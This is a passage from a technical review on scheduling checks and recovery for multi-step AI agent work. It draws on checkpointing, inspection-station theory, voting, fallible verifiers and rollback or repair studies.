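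The match at the highest price is weaker evidence than the other two. There, the formula gives a cost of 71.7 for an interval of 8 and 71.5 for an interval of 16, so either could easily have turned out best. The unrestricted optimum, 11.6 steps, lies between them. The rougher √(V/ε) gives 18 steps, which in a long run would cost about 10% more than the exact optimum. At the two lower prices, the forecasts put the best interval ahead of its nearest competitors by about 8% or more.

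The second test compared five policies for controlling errors: no checks, voting among several samples, a check on each step, rollback of segments, and step checks combined with rollback. Zhao and colleagues fixed the rule for choosing a policy in advance, using only calibration data. The goal was to use the fewest model calls while keeping the chance of a wrong result to at most 10%, with each check counted as 0.874 of a call. The rule selected rollback with a check every four steps. Of the policies that met the 10% target on 100 new chains, this one used the fewest calls. It failed once and averaged 25.2 calls, as forecast.

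That forecast used more than the simple formula, which alone gives 23.8, just below the 95% interval of 24.1 to 26.4 around the measured cost. With a perfect check and unlimited retries, there would also have been no failures. The contest therefore supports the choice of policy more strongly than it supports the exact law.

The check is the main limitation of both tests. Several multiplications and additions in a row reduce to one multiplication and one addition, so a program can check a whole segment in a single calculation, but that calculation would also produce the right answer without any model. The price of 0.874 was measured by asking GPT-6 Astra for a yes-or-no verdict, whereas the program did the segment checks in the contest. A test suite or a model acting as judge would miss some errors and reject some good work, which would change both the cost and the best interval.

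The task was also synthetic, with 16 steps of the same kind. Even so, error rates varied sharply from one number in the chain to another. After a rollback, the agent has to process the same difficult number again, so retries can take more attempts than you would expect from the average error rate. Error rates will probably vary more between steps for an agent that edits software or searches the web, and they may also change as the run goes on.

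### When to check every step or only at the end

The formula also gives the conditions under which an extreme is best. Comparing T(1) with T(2) shows that a check after every step is cheapest if

V ≤ 2ε/(1 − 2ε).

At an error rate of 2%, checking every step is worthwhile only if a check uses no more than about 4% of the resources of a step. A small program that validates a command may meet that limit, but a call to a second model of similar size rarely does. At an error rate of 20%, the limit rises to two thirds of the resources of a step, so for very unreliable agents, much heavier checks can be worthwhile at every step.

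At the other extreme, a single check at the end is best when adding one in the middle would not pay. Let s be the probability that half the run goes right. The final check alone costs (n + V)/s², and two equal segments cost (n + 2V)/s. If s is greater than one half, the final check alone is cheaper when

V ≥ n(1 − s)/(2s − 1).

For a run of ten steps with a 2% error rate, checking only at the end is best when V ≥ 1.2, which the standard check meets with V = 2. For the standard run of 60 steps, V would have to be about 300, five times the length of the run.

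If s is less than one half, using two segments is better than checking only at the end, however large V is. An agent that checks only at the end must run that check on every failed attempt, and with s below one half it fails so often that it performs more checks in total than an agent with two segments. At an error rate of 2%, this happens in any run of 69 steps or more. Similarly, as V grows, k* never rises above 1/β, which is about 50 steps at this error rate. Daly found the same kind of limit for crashes. However slow the saves are, the interval between them should not exceed the average time between crashes.

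These results assume that a check costs the same however much work it covers. If its cost has a fixed part and a part that grows with the segment, only the fixed part gives a reason to wait. Zhao and colleagues point out what follows if there is no fixed part. Suppose that a check costs v for each step it covers. Then

T(k) = n(1 + v)(1 − ε)^(−k),

which rises with k, so the best interval is a single step. If a reviewer needs a fifth of a step for each step reviewed, for example, checking every step of the standard run costs 73 steps, and checking every ten steps costs 88. The reviewer reads the same amount of new work either way, and the longer interval only adds repetition. In practice, a reviewer usually has to read the task description first, which is a fixed cost, and even a small one moves the optimum away from one step.

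### A million steps with a vote on each

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into the smallest possible steps. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. An error rate of one in a thousand moves would leave practically no chance of completing it without a mistake.

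Each call to the model, gpt-4.1-mini, produced one move and the resulting position. The prompt contained only the current position, the previous move and a strategy that solves the puzzle, so the model had to follow a strategy rather than find one. The system had no outside check. It sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other, and it discarded answers that were too long or had the wrong format. It completed all the moves without an error.

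The mathematics of voting explains why so small a lead was enough. Suppose that each sample is right with probability p and, as the worst case, that all wrong samples agree with each other. The right answer is then the first to lead by r votes with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^r).

If one sample in a thousand is wrong, a lead of two fails about once in a million moves, so the chance of at least one error over the whole puzzle is 65%. A lead of three fails about once in a billion moves, which reduces that chance to 0.1%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent between samples. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, Meyerson and colleagues found no move that was wrong both times. The full run had exceptions, however, including one move that needed 18 rounds of voting.

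Voting checks a piece of work by repeating it. Each vote on m moves costs as much as producing m moves, so the cost of voting is proportional to the amount of work it covers. Voting therefore belongs after every step, by the argument about proportional costs. Meyerson and colleagues derived essentially this result. In their model, the cost of the whole task contains the factor p^(−(m−1)), which grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, just as (1 − ε)^(−k) grows with the length of a segment.

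At low error rates, though, that growth starts slowly. With one error per thousand moves, making ten moves per call would raise the cost by only 0.9%, while 1,000 moves per call would multiply it by 2.7. The model also omits the cost of reading the prompt on every call, which longer calls would spread over more moves. However, it assumes that the error rate per move does not rise in longer calls, which Meyerson and colleagues give reasons to doubt. The experiment shows that single-step voting can work over a very long run, but a somewhat larger step might have been cheaper.

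Voting also takes more compute than using a good check. A lead of three needs at least three calls per move. At the same error rate, a perfect check that took as much compute as two calls would be best placed after about every 44 moves, for a total equivalent to only 1.09 calls per move. The lead required grows slowly with the length of the run, whereas the compute per step with a perfect check stays the same. Voting at every step makes most sense when no such check exists and the right answer to each step is clearly the most likely one.

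Work given to a stronger model may not need to be divided so finely. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 mathematics problems, in which each problem depended on the answer to the one before. When the model solved one problem per call and a second call checked each answer, all 70 chains were right, at an average of 3,217 input tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per chain. When it solved the whole chain in a single call without a check, 65 of the 70 final answers were right, at 1,311 input tokens. A difference of five chains could be due to chance. For this model, a chain of 16 problems was close to being one fairly reliable step, so the formula would use the call as the unit of work and 7% as the error rate per call.

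## Checks that miss errors or reject good work

The formulas for rollback assume a perfect check, but most real checks make two kinds of mistake. They reject some correct work (with probability f) and accept some wrong work (with probability 1 − d). Quality engineers call these type I and type II errors. Mandroli and colleagues list 26 papers that allow for inspection errors. Nineteen include both kinds, five include only missed defects, and two include only false rejections.

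### Why most rejections can be mistaken

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its steps wrong, and a check after every step catches 70% of the wrong ones (d = 0.7) but also rejects 10% of the right ones (f = 0.1). Out of 1,000 steps that build on correct work, 20 go wrong and 980 go right. The check rejects 14 of the wrong steps and 98 of the right ones, so only 14 of the 112 rejections, or one in eight, are correct.

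Most rejections are false because there are 49 correct steps for every wrong one. Catching all 20 errors would raise the share of rejections that are deserved to only 17%, while cutting the false-rejection rate f from 10% to 1% would raise it to 59%.

The share also rises if the agent checks less often. After ten steps, 18% of runs contain an error, and a check with the same d and f would then be right in 61% of its rejections. However, each false rejection now discards ten steps instead of one. If a check catches every error but falsely rejects right work with probability f, a segment passes with probability (1 − ε)^k × (1 − f), so the expected cost is

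T(k) = (n/k)(k + V)(1 − ε)^(−k) / (1 − f).

The factor 1/(1 − f) does not depend on k, so false rejections add work to the run but leave the best interval unchanged, as long as f is the same for short and long segments. In the standard case, f = 0.1 raises the minimum work from 88 steps to 98.

### Planning with the probability of a defect

Missed errors cause a different problem, because White's shortest-route method relies on perfect inspection. With fallible inspection, a defect can pass through several stations undetected, so the planner has to track the probability p that the item is already defective. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (Eppen and Hurst, 1974) does this with dynamic programming, working backwards from the end of the line to find the cheapest action for each possible p.

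When an item passes a check, p falls to

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

After ten unchecked steps in the standard case, p is 18%. Passing a check with d = 0.7 and f = 0.1 lowers it to 7%. Ten more steps then raise it to 24%, so p is higher at the second check than it was at the first.

Eppen and Hurst showed that the lowest expected cost is a piecewise linear and concave function of p. Any fixed plan for the rest of the line, including what to do after each test result, has one expected cost if the item is good now and another if it is defective. The plan's overall expected cost is the average of the two, weighted by p, so it plots as a straight line against p. The lowest expected cost at each p is on the lowest of these lines, so its graph is made of straight pieces and never bends upwards.

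The best policy is usually to inspect only when p is above some threshold, but Eppen and Hurst found exceptions. To see how one can arise, suppose that a quick check is available now at a cost of 1, and a thorough one later at a cost of 5. The quick check catches half of all defects and the thorough one catches all of them. Neither rejects good items, repairs are free and always work, and no new defects arise between the checks. A defect that gets through both costs 100.

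| Probability of a defect now | Cheapest plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | No checks | 100p |
| 2% to 8% | Quick check only | 1 + 50p |
| 8% to 40% | Thorough check only | 5 |
| Above 40% | Quick check, then the thorough one if the item passes | 6 − 2.5p |

Between 8% and 40%, the thorough check is worth its cost and makes the quick one unnecessary. Above 40%, the quick check becomes worthwhile again because it often finds the defect and saves the cost of the thorough one. A planner who ran the quick check above a single threshold would waste money between 8% and 40%.

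All this assumes that the planner knows d and f. Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy in Serial Production*, compared inspectors whose error rates are constant and known with inspectors whose error rates vary at random. Under some conditions, the level of predictable error strongly affected the best number of stations, their placement and the cost per good unit. Variation in the inspectors' performance hardly mattered.

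A likely reason is that the expected loss from a single check depends only on the average error rate. An inspector who catches 90% of defects on half the days and 50% on the others misses 30% overall, the same as one who always catches 70%. The variation matters if the same inspector checks an item twice on the same day. Two checks then miss 13% of defects on average, compared with 9% for the inspector who always catches 70%.

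### Circuit boards at Hewlett-Packard

Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, applied a model in which tests can miss defects and reject good boards to a Hewlett-Packard plant that made about 50 types of circuit board. The plant ran every assembled board through three tests: an in-circuit test that measured each component, a functional test that simulated working conditions, and a system test of the finished product. Its managers estimated that inspection made up about half of total manufacturing cost.

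About 55% of the components that the in-circuit test rejected were good. Chevalier and Wein assumed that a false rejection cost as much as a true one, because technicians had to investigate every possible cause before they could conclude that a rejection was false.

The model determines which tests to run and which measurements to accept. At the best cutoff, the probability that a component is bad equals the cost of one more repair now divided by the cost of passing one more defect to the next stage. The same rule applies to a check on an agent's steps that gives a score instead of a verdict. If rejecting a step adds three steps of work and letting an error through adds 60, the check should reject any step with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. A large share of a check's rejections can therefore be mistaken even when its cutoff is well set.

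For three representative types of board, the model recommended dropping at least one test:

| Board type | Tests to keep | Predicted saving in inspection cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In-circuit and system | 20% |
| 2 | Functional | 23% |
| 3 | Functional and system | 6.5% |

These savings are predictions based on a rough extrapolation. The quality of boards at each test depends on the tests before it, but the plant had always run all three, so it had no data on what would happen if it skipped one. Chevalier and Wein assumed that the number of false rejections at a test would stay the same and that missed defects would grow in proportion to incoming ones. Logs from an agent that always checks at the same points also lack data on what happens when a check is skipped.

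Chevalier and Wein could not calculate the best cutoffs because even an experiment with nearly 24,000 measurements left the variance estimates uncertain by about 50% in either direction. They instead proposed simpler cutoffs, at the points where a component was as likely to be good as bad, and predicted a saving of roughly 5% on the in-circuit test for one type of board. The experiment also showed that the tests for all four inductors on the board could not distinguish good ones from bad, because the measurement error varied more than the inductors themselves.

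The plant used the model for about two years and stopped running in-circuit tests on several boards, although its managers had leaned towards using those tests more and dropping functional tests. The engineers believed the changes saved a lot of money, but they could not separate the savings from the effects of other changes. Eventually new technology made the model obsolete, and nobody at the plant could adapt it.

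### Repeating a check

When a check misses too many errors, an obvious remedy is to repeat it. Mandroli and colleagues list six papers on production lines that allow repeated inspection. *Location and sequencing of imperfect inspection operations in serial multi-stage production systems* (1991) goes further. It covers how to choose both the place and the order of several fallible inspections, and it allows for errors in repair.

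For agents, Zhao and colleagues derived an exact formula. The agent attempts a step and runs t checks on the result. If all of them accept, it moves on. Otherwise it makes a fresh attempt at the same step. A single attempt is right and accepted with probability

a = (1 − ε)(1 − f)^t,

and wrong but accepted with probability

b = ε(1 − d)^t.

The agent therefore needs 1/(a + b) attempts per step on average, and an accepted step is wrong with probability q = b/(a + b). If the same rates apply to every step, the probability that a run of n steps ends with at least one error is 1 − (1 − q)^n. This assumes that a missed error is never corrected, because later checks cover only later steps.

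The table shows the formula's results for the standard run of 60 steps, with d = 0.7 and f = 0.1. The last two columns give the total work, measured in steps, if every attempt runs all its checks.

| Checks per step | Attempts per step | Chance that the run ends wrong | Cost if V = 0.1 | Cost if V = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.33 | 74 | 203 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.13 | 90 | 377 |
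| 3 | 1.40 | 0.04 | 109 | 587 |

Each additional check multiplies the odds that an accepted step is wrong by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is one third here. Repetition therefore helps only if d is greater than f. If they are equal, as with the Hewlett-Packard inductors, the check rejects right and wrong work equally often, and repeating it adds effort without lowering the odds of error. Repetition also doesn't help if d = 1, because one check removes all errors.

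False rejections also accumulate. If each check rejects 10% of correct steps (f = 0.1), three checks in a row reject 27% of them. Longer runs need more checks per step to reach the same final reliability, so they also need more attempts per step. If each check catches 70% of errors (d = 0.7), a run ten times as long needs about 25% more attempts per step when f = 0.1, and about 2.6 times as many when f = 0.3.

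The formula assumes the checks on a step make their mistakes independently. Running the same deterministic test suite twice adds nothing, and a model that shares the worker's blind spots may miss the same error every time. Zhao and colleagues point out that q = b/(a + b) still holds for dependent checks if a and b describe the whole procedure. A planner can therefore measure how often the complete set of checks accepts right and wrong work instead of multiplying the rates of single checks.

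Repeating checks on every step adds a lot of work when V is large, and it is often unnecessary. Suppose the agent checks once every ten steps and redoes the whole segment after a rejection. If d and f stay the same for the longer segment, 35% of runs end wrong, compared with 33% when the agent checks every step, and the total work with V = 2 falls from 203 steps to 91. Checking more often hardly reduces the number of wrong results because each error still gets only one check. Running two checks every ten steps lowers the share of wrong runs to 14% and takes 124 steps of work, while running two checks on every step lowers it to 13% but takes 377.

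An agent can also combine cheap, fallible checks on each step with a reliable check on each segment. Zhao and colleagues give the cost of this policy when the segment check is perfect:

T(t, k) = (n/k)(k·g + V)(1 − q)^(−k).

Here, g is the average work needed to get one step accepted, including its t checks and any repeated attempts, and V is the work needed for the segment check. In the standard case, the total work with segment checks alone equals 88 steps. Adding a step check that takes a tenth of the work of a step and catches 70% of errors lowers the total to 82 if the check never rejects correct steps. If it rejects 10% of correct steps, the total rises to 91, which is more than without the step check.

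### Cheap checks between guaranteed ones

People who run large scientific programs face a similar choice between a guaranteed verification, which finds every silent error but takes a long time, and a partial verification, which is much faster but misses some errors. For example, checking a smooth physical simulation for values that do not fit their neighbours finds about half of all errors, with almost no false alarms.

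*Assessing the Impact of Partial Verifications Against Silent Data Corruptions* (Cavelan, Raina and colleagues, 2015) shows how to combine partial and guaranteed checks. The program runs several partial checks, then a guaranteed check, then saves its state. If any check finds an error, the program returns to the last save.

Let W be the amount of work between two saves, λ the error rate per unit of work, and G the total cost of the checks and the save. Let h be the share of W that an average error wastes. The overhead per unit of work is about

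G/W + λhW,

which is lowest at W = √(G/(λh)), where it equals 2√(λGh). The planner therefore has to minimise the product G × h. With only a guaranteed check, h = 1, which gives the earlier formula for silent errors. Each partial check raises G a little and lowers h by stopping some faulty work early.

With one partial check, the best place is the middle. Half of all errors happen before it. It catches a fraction d of those and saves the second half of the work each time, so h = 1 − d/4. If V is the cost of the partial check, V* that of the guaranteed check and C that of the save, the partial check pays when

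V < (V* + C) × d/(4 − d).

A check that catches 70% of errors is worth adding only if it uses less than about 21% of the resources that the guaranteed check and save use together. If one partial check in the middle is not worth adding, several will not be either, because each further check brings a smaller benefit.

With m partial checks of the same kind, equal spacing is no longer best. The first and last segments should be equally long, and each segment between them should be d times that length. The first partial check can only find errors from the segment before it, while later ones get another chance at errors that earlier checks missed. The first segment therefore has to be longer to give its check as much to find. The last segment is longer because a catch by the last partial check saves only the work in that segment. With these positions,

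h = ½ [1 + (2 − d)/((m − 1)d + 2)].

Cavelan and colleagues rate each kind of partial check by dividing its accuracy, measured as d/(2 − d), by the time it takes relative to V* + C. The check with the highest ratio gives the lowest overhead, apart from small rounding effects. If the highest ratio is 2 or less, no partial check is worthwhile. In their example, an error occurred every 8.8 hours on average, a save took 600 seconds and a guaranteed check took 300. The best partial check took 30 seconds and caught 80% of errors. The best arrangement used five of these checks between saves, with segments of 1,411 seconds at the ends and 1,128 seconds in between. This reduced the overhead from 33.8% to 28.6%.

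In *Coping with Recall and Precision of Soft Error Detectors*, Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2016) extended the analysis to combinations of different checks. In their main comparison, errors were equally frequent, but the guaranteed check and the save each took 600 seconds.

| Partial check | Seconds per check | Share of errors caught | Best number between saves | Predicted overhead | Simulated overhead |
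|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 39.0% | 40.4% |
| Fast | 3 | 50% | 33 | 29.9% | 30.3% |
| Medium | 6 | 80% | 17 | 29.9% | 30.7% |
| Slow | 30 | 95% | 6 | 31.8% | 32.5% |

The slow check caught the most errors but was the worst of the three partial checks. The fast and medium checks had the same ratio of accuracy to running time and the same predicted overhead. Finding the best mixture of checks is computationally hard in general (NP-complete), but mixing checks gains little in practice. When a mixture was best, using only one kind of check increased the overhead by at most 0.002 percentage points.

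The gain is likely to be smaller for an agent than in these examples, because the ratio of the guaranteed check's work to the partial check's is lower. In the standard case with V* = 2, no overhead for saving, and a partial check that takes a tenth of the work of a step and catches 70% of errors, the formulas give about four partial checks in every 13 or 14 steps. This reduces the overhead from 40% to 36%. The formulas are also less exact here than for a supercomputer, because they rely on errors being rare.

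The results depend on partial checks being independent. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues justify this by arguing that a missed error either disappears or spreads through the data, so the next check runs on changed data. They never place two checks in a row. An agent's error may also spread as later steps build on it, but a wrong assumption in the plan can stay equally hard to detect throughout the run.

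### How many false alarms a partial check can have

The partial checks in these calculations never reject correct work. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues proved that if a partial check rejects correct work at any fixed rate above zero, the best plan leaves that check out once errors are rare enough. The benefit of catching errors early shrinks as errors become rarer, but false alarms still cause just as many rollbacks.

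The theorem refers to precision, the share of rejections that are deserved, but its proof uses 1 − f, the probability that a check raises no alarm when there is no error. The theorem therefore applies to f, the probability that a check raises an alarm when there is no error, rather than to precision.

An agent makes errors much more often than a supercomputer, so a partial check can be useful to it despite some false alarms. Suppose the standard agent runs a perfect check every ten steps, and we add a partial check halfway that again takes a tenth as much work as a step and has d = 0.7. If a rejection sends the agent back to the start of the segment, the partial check saves work as long as f is below about 6.5%. If only one step in a thousand goes wrong, the best interval between perfect checks is about 44 steps, and the partial check saves work only if f is below about 1%. A partial check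 that saves work for one model can therefore add work when a more reliable model replaces it.

Many checks have a threshold, and adjusting it to catch more errors also causes more false alarms. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues suggest first setting a strict limit on false alarms, then measuring how many errors the check still catches. This makes sense for intermediate checks because the guaranteed check will catch any errors they miss.

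### When no check is guaranteed

A check guaranteed to catch every error may not exist. In *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*, Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025) call perfect detectors "more a perspective than an actual proposal" and compare two alternatives for programs that repeat the same kind of calculation.

In replication, the program repeats each segment until two attempts give the same result, then accepts that result. This needs no knowledge of the application, but it at least doubles the work. It is reliable only if two faulty attempts never produce the same wrong answer.

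The other is a partial check for errors that grow more visible over time. It may miss a recent error but always finds it within D iterations, so a passed check proves only that the state was correct some time ago. The program therefore keeps several saved states and, when a check finds an error, returns to the newest one that is old enough to be known correct. With two saves, for example, it can check every D − 1 iterations. A passed check confirms that the previous save is correct, and the program can then delete the one before it.

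Benoit and colleagues ran simulations of 100,000 iterations in which a check took as long as one iteration and a save took as long as three. The partial check was about twice as fast as replication when errors were rare. Replication was faster only when errors were very frequent, at about 0.8% of iterations, and could stay hidden for up to 100 iterations. The maximum delay D mattered far more than the chance of finding an error at any one iteration. Benoit and colleagues assumed that there were no false alarms and left the effect of false alarms to future work.

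The standard agent's error rate of 2% per step is more than twice the highest rate in these simulations, so replication could be competitive for an agent whose errors stay hidden for a long time. But replication needs results that can be compared exactly, and two correct attempts at a software change will usually differ in their text. Two attempts by the same model may well share a mistake, too. The partial check is also hard to rely on, because an agent's error may not become visible within a fixed number of steps.

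## What happens after a check fails

In the rollback formulas, an agent discards the whole segment when a check fails. It could instead find the first error and redo the work from there, or repair the error and keep everything that doesn't depend on it. Suppose a check after 14 steps fails because step 9 went wrong. Full rollback repeats all 14 steps, while redoing from the first error repeats only six. Repair changes step 9 and any later work that depends on it. When recovery takes less work, the agent loses less by finding an error late, so it can usually wait longer between checks.

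### How recovery changes the best interval

Redoing from the first error has a simple exact cost if the check is perfect and finding the error is free. On average, each step goes wrong ε/(1 − ε) times before it goes right. When step m of a k-step segment goes wrong, the agent repeats the k − m + 1 steps from there to the check and then runs the check again. Averaged over all positions, that is (k + 1)/2 steps plus a check. The expected cost of a segment is therefore

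k + V + k × ε/(1 − ε) × (V + (k + 1)/2).

The cost per step is lowest at k* = √(2V(1 − ε)/ε). In the standard case this is 14 steps, compared with nine for full rollback. The factor of 2 also appears in Young's formula for crashes, because in both cases an error wastes about half a segment of work on average.

The table compares total work for the standard run of 60 steps. The last column assumes that a repair always succeeds, takes five steps of work including a new check, and leaves nothing else to fix.

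| Steps between checks | Full rollback | Redo from first error | Repair in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90 | 87 | 86 |
| 10 | 88 | 81 | 78 |
| 15 | 92 | 80 | 74 |
| 30 | 117 | 85 | 70 |
| 60 | 208 | 102 | 68 |

Under these assumptions, repairs take six steps in total wherever the checks are, so a single check at the end is cheapest.

More generally, suppose that recovering from an error takes A + Bk steps. The overhead per step is then about V/k + ε(A + Bk), which is lowest at k = √(V/(εB)). The best interval doesn't depend on A, and it doubles when B is cut to a quarter. B is 1 for full rollback and ½ for redoing from the first error. For most repairs, B is probably between 0 and ½, because only some of the later work depends on the error. If a quarter of the later steps do, B is ⅛ and the best interval is about 28 steps.

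Finding the error also takes work. If the agent examines the steps one by one from the last checkpoint, and examining a step takes c times as much work as redoing it, B rises to about (1 + c)/2. At c = 1, the search saves no work over full rollback.

An agent that has saved its intermediate states can instead check the state halfway through the failed segment. If that state is right, which happens about half the time, the agent keeps the first half of the segment. For a stretch of L steps, the check saves about L/4 steps on average, so it is worthwhile only if L > 4V. In the standard case, only one such check is worthwhile in a failed segment of 14 steps.

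*A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (Fasi, Langou and colleagues, 2015) studies how to repair errors in a program that solves large systems of equations in repeated rounds. The program keeps two checksums of a list of numbers, a plain sum and a sum that multiplies each number by its position. If the number at position p is wrong by e, the first sum is off by e and the second by p × e, so dividing the second difference by the first gives the position. A third checksum distinguishes one error from two.

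The program corrects single errors and rolls back only if a round contains two or more. At an average of 0.02 errors per round, this cuts the chance of a rollback from about 2% to 0.02% per round, so the program can go roughly ten times as long between saves, though it still checks every round. In simulations, correction was faster than rollback alone over a wide range of error rates, but slightly slower than one of the rollback methods when errors were rare, because the extra checksums take time.

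### Repair, restart and rewind in agent runs

Agents have no checksum that identifies the faulty step, and their repairs can fail. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three responses to failure on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Agents that carried on from the failed state solved 78.7% of tasks. Agents that restarted from the beginning with notes on earlier attempts solved 70.8%. Agents that chose an earlier checkpoint and returned to it with notes solved 83.1%. Steps and tokens were unlimited, so the comparison doesn't account for how many each approach used.

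Another of their tasks shows how carrying on and restarting can both fail. An agent had to repair a software library and then generate a catalog without changing six deliberately malformed test files. It repaired the library correctly but ran the catalog generator with a wrong setting, which overwrote the test files. When it carried on, it could not recreate the originals exactly. Restarting brought the files back but discarded the good repairs, and all 26 restarts failed. When an agent instead returned to the checkpoint just before the generator ran, it kept the repairs and finished the task.

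Zhuang and colleagues also started both methods from the same 50 failed states. Carrying on rescued 8% of the runs and rewinding rescued 30%. However, carrying on had already failed five times in a row at the same requirement in every run, so the comparison favours rewinding. The result is probably weak evidence about errors that a check finds early.

Locating an error in an agent run is hard too. *PIVOT* (2026) resumed failed travel-planning runs from successive points to find the last one from which a model could still succeed. That point was in the middle of the run in 14 of the 20 cases that could be labeled, although wrong values typically appeared only in the final plan. A single attempt to locate it came within one step of the majority answer in 63% of cases. Even so, repairing the existing work scored 5.6 points higher than planning again from scratch when both used the same diagnosis.

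*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats repair in place as a rollback of zero steps. Its rule is to return to the latest checkpoint that does not contain the cause of the failure. When it is unclear where the error occurred, going back slightly too far seems safer, because each extra step back means repeating one step, whereas a checkpoint saved after the error still contains it.

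### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou and colleagues based their timing model on how people handle an agent's mistakes. In a preliminary study, eight people mostly followed the same pattern. They checked whether the result was right and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error. They then corrected the agent, which redid the work from that step.

Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i. Let T(i, j) be the expected time still needed if the next check comes after step j, and let F(i) be the lowest such time over all choices of j. Then

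T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(i, j) × F(j) + Σ Q(i, m) × [diagnose(i + 1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + F(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over m from i + 1 to j. P(i, j) is the probability that all steps from i + 1 to j are right, and Q(i, m) is the probability that the first error is at step m. In words, the user always spends time confirming. If the work is right, the task continues from step j. If not, the user examines the steps up to the first error and corrects it, the agent repeats the steps from there to j, and the plan resumes from the last correct step.

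The model leaves out the time to run each step once because it is the same under every plan. The time to explain a correction does not affect which plan is best either, because every error needs one correction wherever the checks are.

The paper's example has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time, and corrections take none. The calculation starts at the end. Once step 4 is confirmed, the only option is to check after step 5, so

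F(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + F(4)),

which gives F(4) = 1.3/0.85 ≈ 1.53. With step 3 confirmed, checking next after step 4 takes 3.06 units and waiting until step 5 takes 2.39, so waiting is better. Continuing backwards gives:

| Last confirmed step | Best next check | Expected time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | after step 5 | 1.53 |
| 3 | after step 5 | 2.39 |
| 2 | after step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 | after step 3 | 5.48 |
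| None | after step 2 | 7.51 |

The best plan is therefore to check after steps 2 and 5. It takes 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The first check comes right after the two least reliable steps. The row for step 1 matters only if step 2 goes wrong and the user returns to that point. (The paper appears to label each starting point by the next step to run, so its "state 1" is the start of the task.)

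In further simulations, Zhou and colleagues found that faster diagnosis or faster redoing led to wider gaps between checks, as the general formula predicts. They also found that checking at random points, at the best frequency, was only slightly slower than following the calculated plan, another sign of a flat optimum.

### The study with 48 people

In the main study, 48 participants each supervised shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks of 8 to 16 steps, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The average time fell from 264.7 seconds with the single check to 228.9 seconds with intermediate checks, a 13.54% reduction, and 81% of participants preferred intermediate confirmation.

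The saving depended on where the error occurred. Intermediate checks saved about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

The agent was a simulation that showed prepared screens. The experimenters set its speed at 10 or 20 seconds per step and decided where it would go wrong. Waiting for this agent took up 78% of the total time, so the size of the saving depends heavily on those speeds. The experimenters did measure how long real people took to confirm and diagnose.

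All six trials compared for each person also contained an error. At the error rates used to plan the checks, about a third of runs would have no errors, and intermediate checks would only slow those runs down. But first errors would come early more often than in the study, which favours intermediate checks, so the overall effect on the saving is unclear. The study compared intermediate checks only with a check at the end, so it supports checking partway through more than it supports the exact positions calculated from the model.

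People also took 38% less time per confirmation when they checked at intermediate points, because they had fewer steps to review. Part of the time a human check takes therefore grows with the length of the segment, and that part is not a reason to delay the check.

### Checks that can correct and checks that cannot

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) reported a much larger benefit from intermediate checks. They built a chain of four language-model agents that wrote financial reports: a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. After the researcher's stage, they changed 346 numbers across 140 tasks and counted how many of the false numbers remained in the final reports.

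| Checks | False numbers that survived | Reports free of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| At the end only | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| After every handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that when a check happens matters more than whether it happens. But their experiment doesn't separate the effect of a check's placement from the effect of being able to repair errors. After a handoff, the check passed a correction to the next agent. The check at the end could only detect errors, because no agent remained to correct them. It could not have changed the report, so the 2.3-point difference from having no check must come from variation between runs.

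A calculation suggests that repair explains much of the difference. In a separate experiment, a similar program still detected 67.1% of false numbers after the last stage. If an end check had removed that share of the surviving errors, survival would have fallen from 58.4% to about 19%, which is close to 16.2%. This is only an indication, because the two experiments used different models and slightly different checks. A direct test would let the end check send the report back for correction.

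The paper also reports that the last handoff check misses 89.3% of errors, but that figure appears to include errors that earlier checks had already removed. Only 24.6% of the false numbers reached the last check, which caught 10.7% of the original total, or roughly two fifths of those remaining.

The detection rates are better evidence that placement matters. GPT-4o, judging without the correct answers, found 72.0% of the false numbers right after the first stage but only 50.9% after the fourth. More than half of that drop came at the first handoff, because the analyst turned plain figures into calculated ones. So d can fall as later steps transform an error, which is a reason to check early even if errors are easy to repair. But all the errors entered at the same early point, so the experiment cannot show that the first handoff is the best place to check when every agent makes mistakes.

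The handoff checks also had unusually good information because they compared numbers with reference values. Even so, in 87 of the 266 cases where they caught a false number, that number disappeared but the correct one did not replace it. The average quality score was 3.93 out of 5 with the handoff checks and 4.44 with the end check, although the score measured internal consistency and gave no credit for correct numbers.

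### Actions that nobody can undo

Rollback restores only what the agent controls. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), an agent can always cut its context back to an earlier point, but it can restore the outside world only in part. Zhuang and colleagues' system restores workspace files but cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. In the neighbouring field of agents with persistent memory and state, the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works.

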